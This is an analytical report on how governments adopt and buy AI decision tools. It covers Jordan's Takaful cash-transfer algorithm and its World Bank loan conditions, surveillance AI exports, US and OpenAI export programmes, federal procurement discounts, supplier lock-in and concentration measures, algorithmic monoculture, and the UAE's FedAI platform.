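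In a White House (2025) release, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" and promised efficient spending and greater public trust. The order also mentions America's "global AI dominance", so a benefits agency is under pressure partly because of an international rivalry that hardly affects its work.

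It is unclear how much effect the order has had. The rapid growth in federal AI use could also reflect better models and tight budgets. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces both the principles for trustworthy AI and the inventories back to the first Trump administration, so agencies were already under some pressure. A better test would be to compare the large agencies that had to write strategies with the smaller ones that did not, though large agencies also have more money and staff. The order also does not bind states and cities.

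### How a condition changes a decision

Funding conditions can make a government adopt a tool it believes is harmful. Suppose a city expects a fraud-detection system to do $2 million more harm than good, and the state offers a $10 million welfare grant to cities that install one. The city gains a net $8 million by accepting, whereas it would refuse a $1 million grant. A critical evaluation would change its decision only if it raised the expected net harm above $10 million, so evidence matters much less than it would without the grant.

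If a city already wanted the system, the funding condition only changes who pays for it. A researcher who finds the same software in every funded city therefore can't tell how many adopted it because of the funding.

A loan gives the lender less leverage than a grant of the same size, because the borrower has to repay it. The borrower gains only the loan's advantage over its next best source of money, though that advantage can still be large for a poor country in a crisis.

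### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's main cash-transfer programme for poor families, launched in May 2019 and widely known as Takaful, shows how such conditions work in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, the agency that runs it, selected families:

1. The head of the household completes a questionnaire, and the Fund combines the answers with records from 37 government agencies.
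2. The Fund rejects households that fail basic tests, such as having a Jordanian head and living below the official poverty line.
3. An algorithm estimates the income and wealth of the remaining households from 57 weighted indicators, including housing, illness, cars, and water and electricity use. It then ranks them by poverty.
4. The poorest households receive places until none are left.

In the first half of 2022 more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places worth 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The World Bank, an international lender owned by governments, was closely involved. The Bank states in its fact sheet on the programme that the platform "eliminates human decision in the calculation of the eligibility score". Staff still verify some households and handle complaints, so the platform's decisions are subject to review.

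The Bank was involved before Takaful began. In 2013 it provided $2.46 million to create the registry that now supplies the data. In 2018 and 2019 it approved loans totalling $2 billion, of which $200 million was for better social assistance, with improved targeting as a central aim. During the Covid-19 pandemic the Bank financed a large expansion and released part of that money only when Jordan completed specified steps. The World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project* (2022), a loan document, lists several of these steps that directly concern the algorithm.

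| Step for the National Aid Fund | Money allocated | Released by February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a revised targeting method | $10 million | None |
| Use the revised method | $50 million | None |
| Close an older monthly programme to new applicants | $11.33 million | All |
| Move qualifying families from the older programme to Takaful, using Takaful's formula | $75 million | None |

These four steps account for about $146 million of the $388 million that depended on results. Most of the rest depended on enrolling households in Takaful and paying them.

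The Bank's conditions rewarded Jordan for improving the formula and for extending it to families in an older programme. They can't explain why Jordan adopted the algorithm, because Takaful started a year before the Bank approved this project. Jordan had also used poverty targeting since 2004, and its government requested the extra $350 million loan proposed in the 2022 document. But it did so after the pandemic had pushed its budget deficit from 4.9% to 7.3% of national income. Jordan could have refused, but it would have needed another way to pay for the transfers.

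Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, most of them applicants, and found several ways the formula misjudges poverty. High electricity use counts against a family, although poor households often live in badly insulated homes with old appliances. The formula treats a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children as a household of one. One family in a very poor village lost its payments in 2022 and suspected the reason was its car, which it used to fetch water. The interviews show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

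The Bank replied that Takaful is among the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan, and that technology does not replace contact between institutions and people. It estimates that the programme cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. It also says that Jordan's government developed the formula and has revised it several times, and that applicants can see their score, learn why they were excluded and complain about incorrect data. But the National Aid Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights, saying that they were for internal use and constantly changing. Applicants who correct an error in their car's recorded age therefore can't find out how much the car affected their score.

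Both accounts could be right, since a programme can reduce poverty overall and still refuse families who need help. The disagreement is as much about money as about software. There were 400,000 applicants for 120,000 places, so human caseworkers would also have had to turn away about 70% of applicants. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace poverty targeting with benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children and older people. It cites an estimate that a modest version would cost less than 1% of national income in its first year and slightly more than 2% by 2035. The Bank supports universal coverage as a long-term aim but considers targeting one of the most cost-effective options for governments with little money.

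Human Rights Watch found that eight of the Bank's ten borrowing countries in the Middle East and North Africa, including Jordan, had taken loans to build or improve registries and poverty targeting. *Technology and Human Rights* (2024), from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, lists many of the same countries. The loans are well documented, but the claim that they caused governments to adopt these systems is an inference, because governments that already wanted the systems would also have applied for money to build them. Many of the systems are fairly simple scoring formulas. In Human Rights Watch's list of projects, only Tunisia's explicitly includes machine learning.

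A lender can also spread a tool by praising it. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) presents the programme as a recognised example of best practice. Another borrower might copy Jordan because of the programme's results, because the Bank approves of it or because a loan depends on copying it. The same Bank staff could tell the borrower about the results, the approval and the loan condition.

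Governments do not always meet funders' conditions quickly. The Bank has since committed $400 million to a newer social protection programme in Jordan, and had paid out $111 million of it when Ammon News published *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. A new social registry, due by the end of 2025, had been delayed until June 2026.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

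Research on exports has concentrated on surveillance. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues built a database of international deals in facial recognition and related AI. The April 2025 version of the study covers 2008 to 2021. They began with 1,300 sources cited in a report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Software extracted the countries, company and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results and confirmed 313 deals. The team then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in the report, and repeated the process for companies in a financial database that lists 2,878 surveillance AI firms.

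Researchers found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter, but its 250 deals were only about 15% of the total, and the United States was close behind with 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies and the United States to 57.

The database depends on public announcements, so it misses secret deals. American companies might also be more reluctant than Chinese ones to publicise sales to autocrats. Beraja and colleagues point out that companies do announce such sales, and that leaving out the United States barely changed the results of their comparisons of China with the rest of the world. Some of the deals are sales to private companies, which may not be working for a government.

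Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy it from China, relative to China's exports of other advanced technologies and allowing for each buyer's wealth and distance. American exports showed no such tendency.

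The timing of purchases is more revealing. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in political unrest, measured from worldwide news reports, was associated with a 7-percentage-point increase in the chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year, or almost 10 points after further controls. These estimates are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers found no such increase in the years before or after the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI.

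This pattern suggests that demand from the importing governments explains much of the trade. If Chinese promotion were the main cause, sales should follow China's aid or investment more closely than they follow protests in the buyer's country. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology, and that Chinese infrastructure investment did not rise with unrest. Imports of Chinese weapons did show a pattern similar to imports of the technology.

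Supply still matters. Earlier work by the same team found that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning contracts with public security agencies at home, which gave them data and experience. The Chinese government may also subsidise sales to autocracies, though the data can't show whether it does. But these results don't show China forcing governments to buy.

Beraja and colleagues also examined elections in 46 autocracies and weak democracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Election quality fell further in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. This is a correlation, and the purchases may not have caused the decline. A government that decides to tighten its control may both buy cameras and restrict the opposition, and the researchers suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of such a decision.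 Purchases of American surveillance AI showed a similar but less certain pattern, which also suggests that the buyer's intentions, rather than the seller's nationality, explain the link.

Only one of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 countries with fewer imports. The gap is large, but with so few countries, chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about 11% of the time if imports made no difference.

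The study measures the spread of AI directly, which few studies of diffusion do. But a camera system that identifies protesters may only inform the police, who still decide whom to arrest. The data also end before governments could buy generative AI, so they are weak evidence about how software for benefits or permits will spread.

### The American AI exports programme

The United States now promotes AI exports openly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program for allies and partners. Groups of companies offer "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reports that successful groups would get federal loans, government investment, faster licensing and diplomatic support.

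Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export programme by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose a first group of 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce. It also promised them priority in export reviews and renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Applications for support with specific sales abroad were due to open on 30 November, according to the Chinese news site Sina's (新浪网) *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The 33 consortia are sellers, so their number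 doesn't show how many governments will buy.

Little of what the programme advertises concerns official decisions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) gives health care, education, agriculture and transport as examples. A government that buys a package for its hospitals could later use the same models to assess benefit claims, though this is speculation for now.

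In the International Trade Administration's call for proposals, William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of trade, said the government wants to support American jobs and ensure that the world's next AI infrastructure uses "American technology, standards, and values". A colleague described a race that America has to win. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the programme, mentions two stronger forms of help: giving countries incentives to adopt the packages and discouraging "burdensome foreign regulation". If those incentives included aid or trade terms that a country badly needed, the United States would be making adoption a condition of that support rather than just promoting the packages.

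Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most deals are like that, the programme will add little to the spread of AI.

European concerns are about dependence. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, connects the programme with Europe's efforts to build its own technology and with recent disputes over access to the most advanced American models. A government can easily refuse an offer of AI technology at first, but once it has built its services around that technology, an exporting state that can restrict access through export controls has much more influence.

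### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that it runs in coordination with the American government (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help partners build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and raise a national fund for start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build AI infrastructure. The company wanted ten projects in the first phase.

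Eleven countries had joined the programme by January 2026. That month its head, the former British finance minister George Osborne, announced new work on education, health, skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) names the first education partners as Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and an Italian university body.

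None of the projects described in these two announcements hands an official decision to AI. The closest they come is making general promises of more efficient public services. It would therefore be a mistake to count partner countries as adopters of AI decision tools, although teachers and officials who use ChatGPT every day may more readily accept AI in other government work.

OpenAI says it aims to spread "democratic AI", which it defines partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control. It presents the programme as an alternative to authoritarian versions of the technology. But OpenAI did not explain in its launch statement how it would stop a partner government from misusing its products, and one of the first education partners, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI also lists free competition among its democratic principles, while asking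 partners to invest in its own infrastructure project.

Osborne also warns that a few countries could pull ahead while others fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. His own figures make a government partnership look less essential, because Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the leading users of OpenAI's more advanced tools and neither is on the list of first education partners.

Jordan is on that list and has also borrowed from the World Bank to expand Takaful. If it left the education programme, it would lose some AI tools, training and research. Ignoring the Bank's four conditions on targeting would have put $146 million at risk during a pandemic.

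## How separate purchases end with the same suppliers

Governments that adopt AI for different reasons can still end up buying it from the same company. A city that copies its neighbour's fraud-detection policy could choose any system on the market or build its own, but the way governments buy makes the neighbour's system the easiest choice.

A cautious official asks a supplier for existing customers who will vouch for its product. A neighbouring government is the obvious one to phone, and its staff can only describe the system they use. The Pennsylvania officials who wanted to see how nearby governments use AI would probably learn the names of suppliers as well as ways to use it.

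Tenders narrow the choice further. Small governments rarely employ anyone who can write a specification for machine-learning software, so they adapt another government's. If that government wrote its requirements around the system it meant to buy, competing suppliers have to match that system feature by feature. American cities can often skip the tender, because many state laws let them buy on the terms of a contract that another government has already put out to tender. This saves months of work, but it means the city must use the same supplier.

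Security approvals have a similar effect. The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the American government's central purchasing. GSA's *Buy SI*, a guide to its AI contracts, tells agencies that cloud suppliers must have federal security authorisation or be in the process of getting it, and advises them to reuse approvals that other agencies have granted. Agencies therefore save time and money by buying products that others have already approved, while a new company has to find an agency willing to be the first to approve its product.

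These are inferences from purchasing rules. It is unclear how often a city that copies its neighbour's use of AI also buys from the same supplier.

### How a few early purchases can settle a market

Economists say a product has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people use it. W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that chance can then decide which product takes over a market.

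Suppose two fraud-detection systems, A and B, are equally good overall. A suits half of all cities better and B suits the other half, and the cities buy in random order. Each city values the system that suits it $35,000 more than the other. Each purchase of a system also makes it worth $10,000 more to later buyers, through references, reusable approvals and experienced staff for hire.

1. At first every city buys the system that suits it, and the lead moves back and forth by chance.
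2. A lead of three buyers is worth $30,000, which is too little to change anyone's choice.
3. Once A leads by four buyers, its lead is worth $40,000, and cities that B would suit better buy A as well.
4. Every later purchase adds to A's lead, so B never makes another sale.

One of the two systems takes over after 16 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to win at the start. If system A happens to suit the first two cities, its chance of winning rises to 75%. Someone who studied the market years later would find a single supplier and might conclude that it had the better product. If earlier buyers added nothing to a system's value, each system would end up with about half the market.

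The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that convincing cases of a market stuck with a clearly worse product are rare. A company with a better product can pay early buyers to choose it, because it expects to recover the money later. This is a good objection to the idea that chance alone decides which product wins, but it is less reassuring about government AI, because a rich company with an ordinary product can also pay early buyers.

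Arthur's two products also never change. In AI, a reputation that a supplier earned in 2024 may matter little if a rival's 2026 model is far better.

### Licence-plate reader networks

Licence-plate readers have the most obvious increasing returns of any AI that police use. The cameras record passing cars, and software lets officers search the records for a plate. Departments that use the same company's system can let one another search their records, so each new department makes the network more useful to the rest. Ten departments form 45 pairs that could share data, and 100 departments form 4,950. Records from nearby departments are more useful, because a stolen car is more likely to turn up in the next town than 1,000 miles away. A department therefore has a particular reason to buy the system its neighbours use.

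Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, sells the best-known American network of licence-plate readers. Federal agents can also get local data. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives lists Flock's readers among its AI uses and gets access through partners in a joint drug-enforcement programme, according to *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent register of suppliers named in federal AI disclosures.

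That reach helped turn cities against the company. More than 55 localities ended contracts in the year to July 2026 over concerns that federal immigration officials were using the data, according to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited by Curl (2026) in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*. The Los Angeles police dropped Flock that July. By the end of August, the campaign group Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had left since 2021, 90 of them in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the company, reports that San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras. In early December, Flock cut 391 jobs, nearly 30% of its workforce,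 after more than 280 police agencies had cancelled or declined to renew, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026).

These totals are not directly comparable. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and lapsed contracts, and its dates are approximate. Calculating a cancellation rate would also require the number of agencies that remained customers. Still, the jump in August is too large for counting methods alone to explain.

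Data sharing made the network valuable but also objectionable, because a council could set rules for its own cameras but had little control over who searched the pooled records. Increasing returns can also work in reverse, with each department that leaves giving the others less reason to stay. If 20 of 100 departments leave, the number of possible sharing pairs falls by 36%.

Ninety cancellations in a month could mean that cities were copying one another or all reacting to the same news. Cities that leave Flock do not always give up licence-plate readers. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some have switched to rival companies that privacy experts consider no better. One of those rivals, Axon, has continued to grow, according to *Flock Layoffs, Axon’s Growth* (DeFlock The USA, 2026). But Tempe, Arizona, shut off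 all 33 of its readers and decided not to hire another company, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026). If most of the other cities moved to Axon, the market would have a new leader but might be just as concentrated.

### What makes a supplier hard to leave

A city can switch off a camera network overnight because its police can still patrol and investigate, but software that calculates every benefit payment is much harder to remove. Lock-in means that changing supplier or returning to human staff costs more than keeping the current system, even when the current system is worse. Lock-in has four main sources.

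- **Data.** Years of case records may be in the supplier's own format, and the new supplier has to convert and check them.
- **Integration.** Engineers have connected the software to payment, identity and tax systems, and would have to rebuild each connection.
- **Retraining.** Caseworkers know the old screens and scores, and they work more slowly while they learn new ones.
- **Lost staff.** The people who once did the work by hand, or who could judge a replacement, may have left.

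Suppose a city pays $1 million a year for its fraud system, and a rival offers an equally good one for $800,000. Converting the data would cost $300,000, rebuilding the connections $400,000 and retraining staff $200,000. Over a four-year contract, the city would save $800,000 in fees but spend $900,000 on switching, so it stays. The current supplier can charge up to $225,000 a year more than the rival before the city would save money by leaving.

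Money alone can't quickly restore the experience an office loses when it dismisses staff. An office that dismissed its 40 claims examiners, for example, would have to recruit and train new ones while claims kept arriving. The federal government has already lost many of the people who could oversee or replace a supplier. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) reports that the workforce shrank by about 250,000 after February 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative meant to modernise federal technology, cut many recently hired AI specialists and an entire digital services team called 18F. Brookings argues that the losses made AI harder to adopt. They could also make agencies more dependent on suppliers for the AI they do adopt.

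### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of supplier concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. Four equal suppliers give 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500. Four suppliers with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% give 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, including one with four equal suppliers.

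The American government's annual inventory of its AI uses looks like a good source for such a calculation. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%.

Both growth figures are correct because they start from different counts for 2024. In mid-January 2025, the federal chief information officer announced an early total of more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies (Martorana, 2025, *AI in Action*). GovExec's starting figure of 1,757 fits that total. By 23 January, after more submissions arrived, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. This fuller count is the better base, and it gives growth of 69%. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as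 Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) mixes the two counts when it describes a rise from 2,133 as more than a doubling.

Even the 69% increase overstates the change. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency was reporting more fully, with no major change in what it did. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the increase to about 51%. Agencies have also retired about 9% of the uses listed in 2025, and most of the rest are still in development or on trial.

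The inventory omits some of the most important uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, along with most basic and applied research. Agencies can also combine their reporting of 20 everyday uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the inventory also excludes AI deployed through DOGE.

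Leaving out everyday uses is a serious problem for measuring concentration, because these are the uses for which a few large companies sell the most. The US International Trade Commission reported no individual AI uses, but its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) shows staff using Microsoft's Copilot assistant to transcribe meetings, sort email and draft documents, none of which is counted in the 3,611.

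GovExec reports that Microsoft's products "dominated the list", with 102 uses running on some version of Copilot. Anthropic's Claude appeared 25 times. But 102 is less than 3% of the entries, and most entries don't say how the agency obtained its software. The index would be about 6,800 if those 127 uses were the whole market, and about 11 if each of the other entries came from a different supplier. That range is too wide to show how concentrated the federal market is, and the inventory also counts uses rather than spending.

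Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, the label for riskier systems, and according to the register they filled in the supplier field for only 115. Most of the companies listed specialise in areas such as drug dispensing, cryptocurrency tracing or prisoner classification. But the Japanese company NEC appears in nine of the 34 Homeland Security entries that have anything in the field, mostly for checking faces. Agencies can also come to share a supplier without a second purchase. In one of the NEC entries, the immigration enforcement agency uses the company's technology through the border agency and has no contract with NEC itself.

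Agencies also seem to rely more on contractors as projects mature. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details, while earlier-stage projects were split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Contractors may be better at getting projects into service, or newer projects may rely more on agencies' own staff.

### The OneGov discounts

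GSA's OneGov programme negotiates one price for the whole federal government, so agencies don't have to bargain separately. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency. Other companies made similar offers. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 AI orders through the programme, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

Usage-based pricing has since replaced some of the introductory prices. From October 2026, OpenAI offered 50% off tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill by, with no platform fee or minimum order. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a similar arrangement for Claude. GSA's list in late November was as follows:

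| Company | Price | Until | Eligible governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| OpenAI | 50% off usage | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

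The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements could spread the same products beyond the federal government, since a small town can now use terms that GSA negotiated. It is unclear how many towns have done so.

GSA (2026) credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and widening access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings are hard to judge, because a discount saves money only on something an agency would otherwise have bought. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, made a stronger argument for OneGov in a webinar. She said agencies that buy separately lose bargaining power and end up with duplicate products and inconsistent terms.

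Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks the introductory discounts weakened the government's position. FedScoop quotes her warning that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She doubts that the deals tie agencies to one product technically, and worries more that staff will build projects and routines around an assistant and not want to start again.

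Stanton's argument is strongest before agencies depend on a product, and Tillipman's applies once they do. The first renewals went better than Tillipman feared in one respect, because two companies still offer large discounts and require no commitment. But a percentage discount does not cap the bill. An agency that could use ChatGPT freely for a $1 fee now pays for every token, so its total depends on how much its staff have come to rely on ChatGPT.

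OneGov also favours companies big enough to sell for almost nothing for a year. Its first direct contract with a small business came only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Even so, an agency can choose among five AI companies on GSA's list. If they had equal shares of federal use, the index would be 2,000.

### Cloud, model and application

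An AI decision tool has several layers. The cloud is the rented computing it runs on. The model is the general system that interprets text or images. The application is the product an official uses, such as a fraud detector or a permit checker. A market can look competitive at one layer while a few companies control another, so a single index of market concentration for "government AI" would hide these differences.

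Suppose ten cities each choose their own supplier of fraud-detection software, and all ten choose different companies. Eight of the applications are built on the same model, and the other two use one model each. Five applications run on one cloud and five on another. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is then 1,000 for applications, 6,600 for models and 5,000 for clouds.

Federal agencies already use AI tools built by more than one organization, so the name on the application doesn't identify everyone involved. The Social Security Administration names both Microsoft and OpenAI as suppliers of a tool that helps staff assess disability claimants' past work. NEC supplies only the algorithm for one of the border agency's face-checking systems.

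Few governments publish figures on their AI suppliers, so the most useful foreign comparison comes from cloud services in general. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone add at least 1,800 points to the index. The authority also found that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider in a year. Private companies account for much of this spending, so these figures are only indirect evidence about government.

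Concentration looks less settled among suppliers of AI models. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). The eight include cloud providers and the chip maker Nvidia as well as model developers, so fewer than eight compete for any one job. Still, a department worried about depending on one model would want an arrangement like this.

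AI models have also become much cheaper to use. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 calculated that the cost of using a model as capable as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell by a factor of more than 280 in about two years. Lower prices help small application companies compete and let a city test several products before choosing one.

Switching between general-purpose models can be easy too. If a tool uses a model to summarize claimants' letters, a programmer can often switch it to a rival model in a day. Testing takes longer, especially if the tool ranks claims, because a new model may treat borderline cases differently. Even with testing, switching models is far less work than replacing a benefits system. Lock-in is therefore likely to be strongest in the applications that hold case records and weakest in the models they use.

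Anthropic's dealings with the government are an imperfect test of whether agencies can do without a leading supplier. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to drop its products, according to GovExec. By October, GSA was expanding its agreement with the company. The government evidently believed agencies could manage without Anthropic, but the order doesn't show how easily they replaced Claude. Depending on one model is also risky because a dispute unrelated to benefits could interrupt a benefits office's work.

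Open-weight models also limit suppliers' power. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't withdraw it or raise its price. But American agencies may have trouble using them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to a draft contract clause that could exclude open-source AI. Such a rule would remove some of the cheapest alternatives. Purchasing rules therefore partly determine whether governments can use technology that might help them avoid concentration.

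### When every system makes the same mistake

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related models, so their errors coincide. It can do harm even if the shared model is as accurate as the systems it replaced.

Suppose someone who qualifies for help applies to five offices, and each office's software wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants. If the five systems make their errors independently, the chance that all five refuse this person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five offices use one model that gives the applicant the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

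| Outcome for 100,000 qualified people | Five independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No office refuses them | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| Some offices refuse them | 40,950 | 0 |
| All five offices refuse them | 1 | 10,000 |

Both arrangements produce 50,000 wrongful refusals. The shared model harms fewer people, but it leaves 10,000 of them with no other office to turn to. An audit that checked each office's error rate separately would find no difference between the two arrangements.

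People can apply to five employers more easily than to five governments, so the example fits some public services better than others. It could apply to a charity seeking grants from several agencies, or to a family that needs housing, food aid and health cover in the same month. Appeals are a more common case. If a second, independent system with the same 1 in 10 error rate reviews each refusal, 1 in 100 qualified people is refused twice. That rises to 1 in 10 if the reviewing office uses the original model.

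Monoculture also weakens learning between governments. When two cities use different systems and one refuses far more disabled claimants, the gap is a warning that something may be wrong. If both use the same model, they may make the same error and see no gap to investigate. But once someone finds the error, the supplier can correct it everywhere at once.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, describes a subtler problem. In their model, two companies hire from the same group of candidates, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own human evaluator, who is less accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second company to choose gets the next name on the same ranking, errors included, whereas its own evaluator would judge the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under some conditions each company does better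 by choosing the algorithm, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used humans. Two agencies awarding research grants from the same pool of applicants could face this problem, but benefit offices mostly don't, because they aren't competing for the best claimants.

Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues later tested whether related models fail on the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), they found that systems trained on the same data did so more often. Building several systems on one general model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

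*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, random errors would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes across companies.

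That last result weakens the case for relying on several suppliers. Most of these tests used exam questions, and newer models may behave differently on benefit claims, so the size of the problem in government is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, a state could divide its contracts equally among five companies, score 2,000 on the concentration index instead of a monopoly's 10,000, and still have five systems that wrongly refuse many of the same people. A buyer could check for this before signing by running the competing systems on the same past cases with known correct answers and counting how many errors they share.

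## Central platforms, national AI programmes and who controls them

A government that doesn't want to depend on one foreign company can build a national AI platform and make its ministries use it. This reduces supplier concentration across countries. But it can centralise control further at home, because one office then makes choices that each ministry used to make for itself.

Suppose ten countries have twenty ministries each, and all 200 have bought the same American company's software on separate contracts. Each country then builds its own platform with its own model and ends the contracts.

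| | Separate contracts with one company | One platform per country |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers across the ten countries | 1 | 10 |
| Ministries affected by one supplier's error | 200 | 20 |
| Offices that can replace a ministry's software | 200 | 10 |

Central platforms protect ministries from a foreign company's mistakes but give them less say over their own software. If a country's platform rents an American company's model, the ministries lose their choice of software and the country still depends on that company.

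### The United Arab Emirates' programme

The most ambitious national programme is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that AI agents would run 50% of government sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him describing the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

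In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the programme and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The bodies will access the platform through a single National AI Gateway and can reuse one another's agents. The Cabinet wants at least 90% of the models and systems to run inside secure government infrastructure, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

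Two days later the government announced FedAI's first 17 partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) names six of them: four American companies (Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud), the Emirati telecoms group e& and Arabic.AI, a local developer of Arabic language models. Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud are also among nine companies that will help train federal staff (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). This training could add to lock-in.

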